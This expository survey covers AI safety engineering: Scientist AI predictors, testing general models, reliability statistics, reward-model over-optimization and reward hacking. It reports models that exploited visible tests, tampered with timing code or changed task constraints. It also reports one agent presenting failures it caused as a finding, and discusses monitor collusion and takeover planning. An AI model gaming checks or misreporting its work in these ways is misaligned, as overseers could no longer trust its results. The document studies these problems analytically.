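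Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a system with all three properties if people limited its power. Aguirre doubts that such limits would hold. Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), an interview with him, presents autonomy and control as conflicting. In the subtitle of his later essay *Control Inversion*, announced on the *Keep the Future Human* site, he writes that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it."

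### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants AI that is general and intelligent but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

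Ordinary language models learn to continue text as a person would, so they may also learn to deceive or protect themselves as a person might. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text with different labels. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim. Scientist AI's training data would record only that certain people made it, and the system would have to find the best explanation for why they did.

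Its estimates average over all the theories that fit the data. Suppose two theories explain the early results for the lung drug equally well. Under one, the drug damages the liver in 20% of patients, and under the other in 0.1%. The estimated risk is

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.10

A system that settled on one theory might confidently report 0.1%. With an estimate of 10%, the company would know to find out more. Scientist AI could suggest the experiment most likely to tell the two theories apart, and people would decide whether to run it.

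The design is mainly meant to preserve the sixth condition, that the product does not work against its tests or its correction. Developers never reward the system for what happens after people use its answers. They can record those events as data for a later version, but they can't favor a version because its answers led to results they liked. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it answers a question the same way in a test as in use, though testers would still have to think of the right questions.

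Even an honest prediction can change events. If a forecast that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money, the forecast may come true. If several forecasts would each come true once people heard them, a predictor could in effect choose among them. Fornasiere and colleagues propose instead asking the predictor what would happen if it gave each possible answer. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

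Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the safety argument into a formula. They consider harms that would take many coordinated false answers, such as a long series of assurances that dangerous steps are safe. Hardly any predictors with random settings would produce such a series. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do about equally well on the training measure, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

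chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

As an illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The 2026 paper gives reasons to think both quantities are small, chiefly that training never rewards harm, but it doesn't measure them for a real system.

A skeptic can reply that a system might develop goals by accident while learning to predict, which would make C large. The 2025 proposal has two answers. First, the system initially treats a theory as 1,024 times less likely for every ten extra bits needed to describe it, and a hidden agenda makes a theory longer to describe. This doesn't cover the neural network that does the calculations, which could also go wrong. The second answer, a looser argument from Bengio and colleagues, is that planning a takeover would use up computation the network needs for accurate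 predictions.

The formula also does not cover honest mistakes. An honest predictor limited to what chemists knew in 1930 might well have approved CFCs. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026, writes that critics also question whether the method would be as sound in practice as in theory and whether it will arrive in time. The 2026 paper sets requirements for labeling the training data but does not give a complete procedure. In July, Bengio's nonprofit LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test the main components at scale.

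### When the parts add up to an agent

Even if every service is safe, a combination of them may behave like an agent. Suppose each of the drug company's services has passed its own tests. The company gets tired of reviewing 50 steps, so it connects the services directly without testing the combined system. A planning service chooses the next task, and other services carry it out and send back the results. Although no single service has the goal of curing the disease, the combined system keeps working toward a cure, finds another route when something blocks it, and may seek more money and laboratory time because these would help.

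Drexler replies that a group of systems need not act as though it had a single goal. He also thinks the systems would collude against people only under unusual conditions that are easy to disrupt, for example by having differently built systems compete and criticize one another's plans. But he writes that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior need further study. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that even narrow AI systems could collude.

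Drexler's reply has weakened since 2019 because companies now build many services on a few large general models. If the system that designs the molecules and the system that screens them are versions of the same model, they may make the same mistakes. The share of poisonous molecules that gets through could then be closer to 10% than to 1%, even without collusion. The services model still makes sense, but developers would have to deliberately make the services independent.

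### From prediction to action

A good predictor can also help people choose actions. A user could list a thousand ways to get the lung drug onto the market, ask Scientist AI how likely each one is to succeed, carry out the most promising one, and then ask again with the results. Every answer would be honest, but the user and the predictor together would form an agent. If the plan most likely to succeed involved hiding a side effect from the regulator, this process would select it.

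Bengio and colleagues described this danger in their original proposal. Their answer is a guardrail, in which the predictor also estimates the probability that each action will cause harm, and the system blocks any action whose probability of harm is above a set limit. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop members of the public from asking what a person or other agent would do, for example how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug.

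A guardrail becomes less reliable when a program searches hard for plans that pass it. Suppose the program considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, so ten get through. If cheating makes those ten look more effective than the harmless ones, the program will choose one of them.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that no guardrail can withstand a fully adversarial planner. He would therefore train the planner and the guardrail together, as one network that also estimates how reliable its answers are, and keep the planner away from questions on which the guardrail has low confidence. This would help only when the network assigns low confidence to its mistaken answers.

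In the same interview, Bengio acknowledged that the world is demanding agents and said his next step is to design one with the same kind of guarantee. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the safety case does not by itself cover agents built on the predictor, and describes these agents as current research. Such an agent would try to achieve its user's goals within safety limits, which comes close to Christiano's intent alignment. Bengio's plan for agents therefore now seems to include something like good intentions, although it would build them on a predictor that has no intentions.

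In the meantime, Bengio would use the predictor to check other companies' agents. Wiblin said Anthropic appeared to be using Mythos to monitor Mythos, which makes little sense if the company doesn't trust the model. Bengio compared a dishonest monitor to a corrupt prison guard. An independently built predictor would be less likely to protect the agent, even if it were less capable.

None of these designs prevents someone else from building a dangerous agent. Bengio now considers it more likely that a small group will use AI to seize power than that people will lose control of it by accident, partly because he thinks he has found a way to prevent such an accident. He wants countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another. Drexler proposes using very capable services to strengthen the world's defenses before anyone builds a superintelligent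 agent. That plan depends on the services coming first, and AI companies are already putting much of their effort into agents.

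## Whether a system with no fixed job can be tested

A large language model has no single specified job, unlike a bridge with a posted weight limit or a vaccine with an approved use. One customer uses the model to draft contracts and another to plan a week of meals, and the developer learns about most of these uses afterward, if at all.

This *generality*, the range of tasks one system can do without being rebuilt, makes two of the six conditions harder to meet: a specified job and tests that resemble use. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) says that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful. The claim "this model is safe" is not explicit in the way a weight limit is.

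### The ladder of generality

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality. Each rung reduces the effort it takes to get a computer to do a new task, so people can get computers to do more tasks with the same effort.

Suppose a company wants to sort its mail into orders and complaints. With conventional programming, someone has to write the rules and so decide what counts as a complaint. With machine learning, a programmer collects letters that people have already sorted, and the computer derives the rules from them. With a language model, an office worker asks for the mail to be sorted in a typed sentence, and a minute later can ask the same model to do something else.

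People specify less in advance at each step. A tester can check a program against its written rules. The sorted letters are a looser specification, but the tester can hold some back and see whether the computer sorts them correctly. The office worker's sentence comes after the developer has finished testing the model, so the developer has to guess what people will ask.

Developers have sometimes failed to anticipate ordinary uses of their systems. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected anyone to continue past a few turns. Google's developers apparently never tried the Gemini image generator on historical figures.

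*A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI, gives some idea of how much developers have to guess. It compares 29 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with a list of 18,797 tasks that American workers do. The benchmarks covered 924 of those tasks, or about 5%. The count omits private tests and benchmarks that models have already mastered. The number of tasks covered also matters less than how well results carry over to other tasks. Skills do carry over, so test results give developers some evidence of how a model will behave on the other 95%.

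### How much testing a rare failure needs

Even a system with a fixed job is hard to test if it must almost never fail. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. If 100 million people each used an AI model for an hour a day, the model would accumulate a billion hours of use in ten days.

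Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such reliability by testing. If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt)

If a system fails once per billion hours, testers would wait a billion hours on average, or about 114,000 years, to see the first failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than that, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, by the same rule of three used in vaccine trials.

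Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean test says about the future. Suppose a tester starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure.

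Both results assume that the failure rate is constant and that the tests have the same mix of inputs as real use. The second also assumes that the tester has no prior reason to trust the program. A tester with a good reason can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from the reason rather than from the tests. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before the test begins.

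A girder that holds 40 tons will hold 30, so bridge engineers can cover a whole range of loads with theory and a few measurements. Software has no such continuity, so a program that has processed a million invoices may fail on one with an odd combination of date and currency. Testers also find the frequent faults first. When testers of one command-and-control system increased the total testing time nearly twelvefold, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In a group of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

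Software can still be very reliable. The telephone switches in the Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990, but engineers could not have proved beforehand by testing that they would. Such proof is sometimes feasible. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli's figures suggest that such a case requires inputs that are rare in use but quick to test. If a program handled one input a day and testers could try one every tenth of a second, they could test it to a very high standard in about 16 months.

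An AI company can also shorten the wait, since it can run far more copies than the ten or so that Butler and Finelli thought testers could usually afford. A million copies would complete a billion hours of work in six weeks. But someone has to judge the results, and spending ten minutes checking each hour of work would take a person more than 80,000 years of full-time labor.

### When the uses change

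More testing does not help much if people start using the system for something else. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that in 1993 nobody could use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. The overall failure rate is an average:

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is the failure rate for one kind of task, and each w is that task's share of use. Suppose a model fails on 5% of legal questions and 0.1% of everything else. If legal questions make up 1% of the tests, the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If law firms then start using the model and half of its questions are legal, the rate rises to about 2.6%, seventeen times as high, although the model has not changed.

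A careful tester would have reported the results on legal questions separately and found the problem in advance. But if the tests had contained no legal questions, running more of the same tests would not have revealed it.

Retraining adds to the difficulty because a developer who corrects the legal answers may introduce a fault somewhere else. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability, so testers have to run the new version for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one.

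### How well test scores predict real work

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The standard example in AI is the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers in 2023. The exam tests knowledge of the law more than the skills lawyers use with clients and in court. Narayanan and Kapoor see a general pattern in which the tasks that matter more are harder to grade. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to grade because there are right answers, but legal filings, which matter more to the profession, are much harder to grade because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

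Models have improved greatly since then, and the gap between tests and work has narrowed but not closed. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

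In November, Epoch tested six newer models and found that none met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for developers who hope to replace those 80,000 years of human checking with AI graders.

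"None on any task" sounds worse than it is, because the set leaned toward tasks that models still failed. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. The set was also small and came from a single organization. The 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is more informative, because it shows how poorly those scores predicted performance on this job.

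Another test of professional work from the same month ranked the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. It puts GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls the model bad at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, since the tests cover different work. If so, a buyer can't learn much from either without knowing which tasks resemble their own.

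The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how quickly such results go out of date. It reports results on a benchmark of paid freelance projects, such as architecture and video, in which an AI agent succeeds if human judges find its work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026.

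### What people find after release

Epoch's October study also found a failure that an average score would hide. Researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models, though its own setup had caused them. A reader who saw only the final report could easily have believed it.

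Tests before release can miss abilities as well as faults. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and its developer could not take the ability back.

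Test results also depend on the software around the model. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, when testers gave it particularly powerful tools, and 63% with the benchmark's standard tools. A developer who tests for a dangerous ability with ordinary tools may therefore underestimate what a determined customer can do with the same model.

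### Testing each application

Narayanan and Kapoor answer much of this well by arguing that people should test the products built on a model and not expect tests of the model alone to settle the matter. Electricity and computers are also general-purpose. Manufacturers can test a toaster without anyone testing electricity for every purpose. Similarly, a hospital that uses a language model only to schedule appointments can test it on scheduling and give it no access to prescriptions. The system then has a specified job again, and the model's skill at unrelated tasks hardly matters.

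Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI agents this way, giving them 50 realistic sets of tax records and asking for finished work. In one case, a woman who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date met the residence rule for a large tax break. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through. A general exam would probably miss this omission. But the case also shows that a job can be partly unspecified even within one application, because clients rely on a tax adviser to raise things they didn't ask about.

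The comparison with electricity and computers fails in one respect, which is that users can't count on a language model to behave exactly as specified. A toaster maker can rely on the voltage at the socket, and a programmer can rely on a processor to add two numbers correctly, because the power company and the chip maker work to exact specifications. A hospital that instructs a language model never to reveal a patient's name has to test whether the model obeys, and test again whenever the developer changes it.

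Some products also have no narrower application to test. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI offers a single agent that fills out forms, updates customer records, analyzes scientific data and installs software. Buyers choose the general agent's job only after all the testing is done.

### Shared faults

Many applications may run on the same model, so they can fail together even if each has passed its own tests. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different scheduling program, and each program has a 1% chance of a serious fault this year. About ten hospitals will have trouble, and the others can take their patients. If all 1,000 rely on the same model and it has the same 1% chance of a fault, the expected number is still ten. But there is now a 99% chance that no hospital has trouble and a 1% chance that all of them do at once, when none can easily take the others' patients.

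Buying from several AI companies would help less than it seems. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. If AI companies also train their models on much of the same text, the models are even more likely to share faults.

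Sharing a model also exposes rare faults sooner, an advantage that the counter-reply tends to leave out. If a fault appears once in a million requests and each hospital makes 1,000 requests a day, a hospital with its own program would wait nearly three years on average to see it. A thousand hospitals sharing a model would see it about once a day, and one repair would fix it for all of them. So shared models suit the engineering loop when faults are mild and show up at different times, but poorly when a fault is severe and the same event triggers it everywhere.

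### Whether generality helps

A general model can make up for gaps in its instructions. Suppose a customer tells a simple program to cancel every subscription the household hasn't used for six months, and it cancels the service that monitors the smoke alarms. A general model can use information about what smoke alarms are for, and would probably request confirmation first. This ability to handle situations that nobody listed is the best reason to think that generality makes AI safer in some ways.

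OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is much better than earlier models at understanding users' intentions and restraining its own behavior. The company designed a new evaluation to test this, based on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers have long revised tests after failures, as Merck did after RotaShield, but a test based on the last incident is only weak evidence about a different kind of failure.

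Better understanding may also make the remaining faults harder to see, because supervisors have fewer obvious errors to prompt them to check the rest of the work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they no longer take the form of simple errors or made-up facts.

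Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why good intentions would be valuable here. If testers knew that a model always tries to do what its user wants, they would have a reason to trust it before testing, just as physics gives bridge engineers a reason to trust a design, and they could extend that trust to untested uses. But they would first have to establish that the model has this disposition outside the tests. If their only evidence is its behavior in tests, they are again inferring untested behavior from tested behavior, and that inference is weaker if the model recognizes tests.

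### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could measure how well tests carry over to new uses. Before a model's release, they would use its results on one set of jobs to predict its failure rates on a second set that the developer had never seen, then compare the predictions with records of actual use. They would have to repeat this for several generations of models. If the predictions were usually right to within a factor of two, generality would not be much of an obstacle to catching everyday failures. If new kinds of failure kept appearing no matter how many jobs testers added, customers would have good reason to trust only tests of their own application, and to be wary of general agents that had not been tested on it.

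The experiment would not settle the question for catastrophic failures, because nobody can observe enough of them to check a predicted probability of one in a billion. People can be confident that such failures are that rare only if they limit what the system can reach, or understand its internal workings well enough to predict what it will do.

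## Whether strong optimization separates measured success from good results

A developer can test a system on the right tasks and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the system may have become very good at raising the score without becoming good at the task. *Optimization power* is how effectively a system, or the process that trains it, finds ways to score highly. Strong optimization makes it harder to meet the third of the six conditions, that people notice failures. If the score keeps rising while the results get worse, people who look only at the score won't see a problem.

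Economists knew about this long before AI. Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who described a version of it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a government judges schools by exam results, teachers may drill pupils on past papers, which makes the results a poorer guide to what the pupils know.

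People often use rough proxies, mostly without harm. Suppose a company drafts two replies to each customer and sends the longer one. Longer replies tend to be more complete, so customers are probably a little better off. If a program instead drafts a million replies and sends the longest, the customer gets forty pages of repetition. Length was a fair guide among ordinary replies, but choosing the longest of a million selects a reply far outside that range.

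Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish this from a milder problem, which is noise. Suppose a score equals true quality X plus an unrelated random error Z, and both follow bell curves. The share of any gain in the score that is real, on average, is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, half the gain is real. That is disappointing, but more optimization still helps. For quality to fall, something else has to go wrong, such as a proxy that breaks down in the unusual cases a strong optimizer seeks out.

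### The over-optimization formula

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how far developers could optimize one common proxy, the *reward model*. A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. Collecting enough human ratings for the experiment would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized against the small models and checked the results with the large one, whose score counted as the true reward.

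In the simplest method, best-of-n, the chatbot writes n answers and the small model picks the one it scores highest. To compare amounts of optimization, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the optimized model's answers differ from the starting model's. It is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the natural logarithm of each answer's probability under the optimized model divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the optimized model favors answers that the starting model seldom gave. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

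With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(a − bd)

The constant a describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors take over. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, values chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, the reward changes like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
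| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. When choosing between two answers, the proxy's errors remove only about 4% of the possible gain. By d = 10, the same proxy's errors cancel all of it, while the small model's own score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

The last two rows are extrapolations, since the largest test used 60,000 answers. With a cruder proxy (b = 0.25), the peak comes much sooner, at d = 2, or about 150 answers. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

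Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of choosing among its answers, followed a similar formula, R(d) = d(a − b ln d), with different constants. Gao and colleagues used it to calculate what happens if developers periodically stop, collect fresh comparisons of the model's new answers and train a new reward model. Under their simplifying assumptions, k rounds of this small-scale engineering loop move the peak k times as far out and make it k times as high. They warn that the formula cannot hold if the rounds become too short.

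### What later research changed

The rise and fall also occurs in several other settings. Some newer training methods learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits those too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training with rubrics, which are checklists for grading an answer. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and fell to around 28% by step 600, while the score used in training rose to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

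A decline is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy overstates every answer's quality by the same amount, it still ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing the top one does no harm. The danger depends on which answers the proxy misjudges. It can be wrong about many answers and cause little trouble if optimization does not favor them.

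That makes the usual test of a reward model less useful than it looks. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge short stories and then used the judges to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, judges that answered immediately produced better writers, so a developer who picked the judge with the best test score would usually have picked the worse trainer. With one of the reasoning judges, the writer's rating from a separate reference judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501 during training. The reference judge was also a language model, trained on Reddit votes, so the fall does not show that human readers would have liked the later stories less.

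Better reward models help, but larger ones are not always better. In the 2022 experiments, b shrank steadily as the small reward models were made larger. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. The models scored the good answer higher 68% to 84% of the time on average. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

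More human feedback also helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on how much any method can gain from M comparisons chosen in advance:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. While K is the smaller term, the ceiling rises in proportion to d, which helps explain the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve. After that, only more data can raise it. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 37%. In experiments across that range, the best true reward grew at close to the predicted rate.

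So 500 times as much feedback might produce about a third more improvement. The ceiling does not apply to feedback that developers collect as they go along, on answers the model has only just learned to give, which the 2022 calculation favors. For safety, having people keep checking a model's latest work probably matters more than starting with a huge set of ratings.

### Objectives that leave something out

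A proxy can also fail because it omits something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a company's content feed that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of these four quantities. Because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The company measures only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

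Suppose the feed starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and about 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.8. As the software shifts attention toward revenue and engagement, which it measures, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20, so the company's incomplete objective has done some good up to this point. But the software continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The measured score has then more than doubled, from 6 to 14.1, while the total benefit has fallen from 20 to 14.1.

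The loss stops there because nothing in this example can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted things can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete objective will eventually push the total below any given level. The proof assumes that more of each thing is better, that the things compete for limited resources, and that extreme trade-offs stop being worthwhile. It also assumes that the objective stays fixed while the system pursues it as far as possible.

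People rarely leave an objective unchanged for that long, and the paper shows that revising it can protect them. If the system sacrifices things the objective omits only when doing so raises its score, people can keep making things better by regularly switching the objective to whatever they currently care about most. This works as long as the system doesn't change the world faster than they can react or interfere with their revisions. These requirements are very close to the fifth and sixth conditions of the engineering loop.

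Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about highly capable systems. They study an agent that understands its environment and does whatever best achieves a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, such an agent is likely to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An incompetent agent is safe by comparison. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

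The same paper finds that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as stopping at the peak does in Gao and colleagues' formula. The theorem's practical importance depends on whether companies will build something close to a perfect optimizer of one unchanging objective, which the theorem cannot establish.

### Social media feeds

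Social media feeds are the closest ordinary precedent for strong optimization, because companies have spent years optimizing them for clicks, replies and time spent. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which list they came from.

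The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. (The standard deviation is the typical spread among the tweets in the chronological list.) Participants said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so the algorithm clearly succeeded by the company's measure, even though it selected political tweets that participants said they wanted less than the chronological ones.

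The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each user had rated most highly. It contained less anger and partisanship, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the user's opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore a proxy too, and optimizing for them might make people angry less often but insulate them more from opposing views. This analysis was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per person.

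Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay why companies have been slow to fix such problems. When a vehicle crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Showing that a feed caused someone's anger or loneliness is much harder. Society has also had a century to develop standards for transport, and few people thought safety was the manufacturer's job in the early decades of the car.

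Research on political opinion shows how hard attribution can be, even with good experiments. Large studies on Facebook and Instagram found that switching off the algorithm made no difference to users' political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving users of X (formerly Twitter) from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks made their opinions more conservative. According to Nature Asia, the effect lasted after users went back to the chronological feed. That may explain the earlier results, because switching off an algorithm would reveal little if it had already changed users' opinions. It took an experiment with nearly 5,000 people to find this effect, which no individual user could have noticed, and whether it counts as a harm is a separate question.

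### Reward hacking in AI models

*Reward hacking* is scoring well in a way that the designers did not intend. In a well-known case that Narayanan and Kapoor mention, software trained to play a boat-racing game learned to earn points by circling forever and hitting the same targets, so it never finished the race. Anyone watching the screen could see the problem. It is harder to see when an AI agent finds the tests that its program must pass and writes code that satisfies only those tests.

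Gao and colleagues thought that the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their own proxies deliberately, and warned that their formula might fail once models could. By 2025 there were signs of such manipulation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, describes cases reported by the research organization METR in which leading models, including Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited visible tests, used cached answers or tampered with the timer that measured their code's speed.

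*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often agents with access to tools took such shortcuts. These are some of its results:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | not given here | 13.9% |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions. The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1-Zero was made, whose exploit rate of 0.6% rose about 23-fold after reinforcement learning. We would expect this increase if stronger optimization caused more hacking. But Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits and completed more tasks than any other model in the table, so high scores do not require hacking.

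These rates apply to only one set of tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* argues against combining rates from different benchmarks, because each rate depends on whether the model could see the tests, how many attempts it made and who decided what counted as an exploit. The models in the table are older than those on sale in late 2026, but the problem has continued in newer ones. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations."

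*School of Reward Hacks*, a study that *Countdown-Code* (2026) cites, reports that language models which learned to hack harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. If that also happens in ordinary training, a developer who tolerates a little cheating on coding tests could end up with a model that is less trustworthy in general, a problem much harder to trace than one confined to coding tests. Because the study taught hacking deliberately, it shows only that the misbehavior can spread. The more important question is how often it spreads in commercial models, whose developers try to prevent hacking.

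### Whether the market would correct it

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some designs are prone to reward hacking, especially those that use reinforcement learning to maximize one objective over a long period. But they expect agents built that way to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended situations. This fits their view that badly controlled AI is unprofitable, since a company would not keep using a system that failed to do its job.

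The benchmark partly supports this reply. R1-Zero, which had by far the highest exploit rate, was closer to a research experiment than a finished product, while the most widely sold models had rates below 1%. Customers who use AI to write software also find out fairly soon if it doesn't run.

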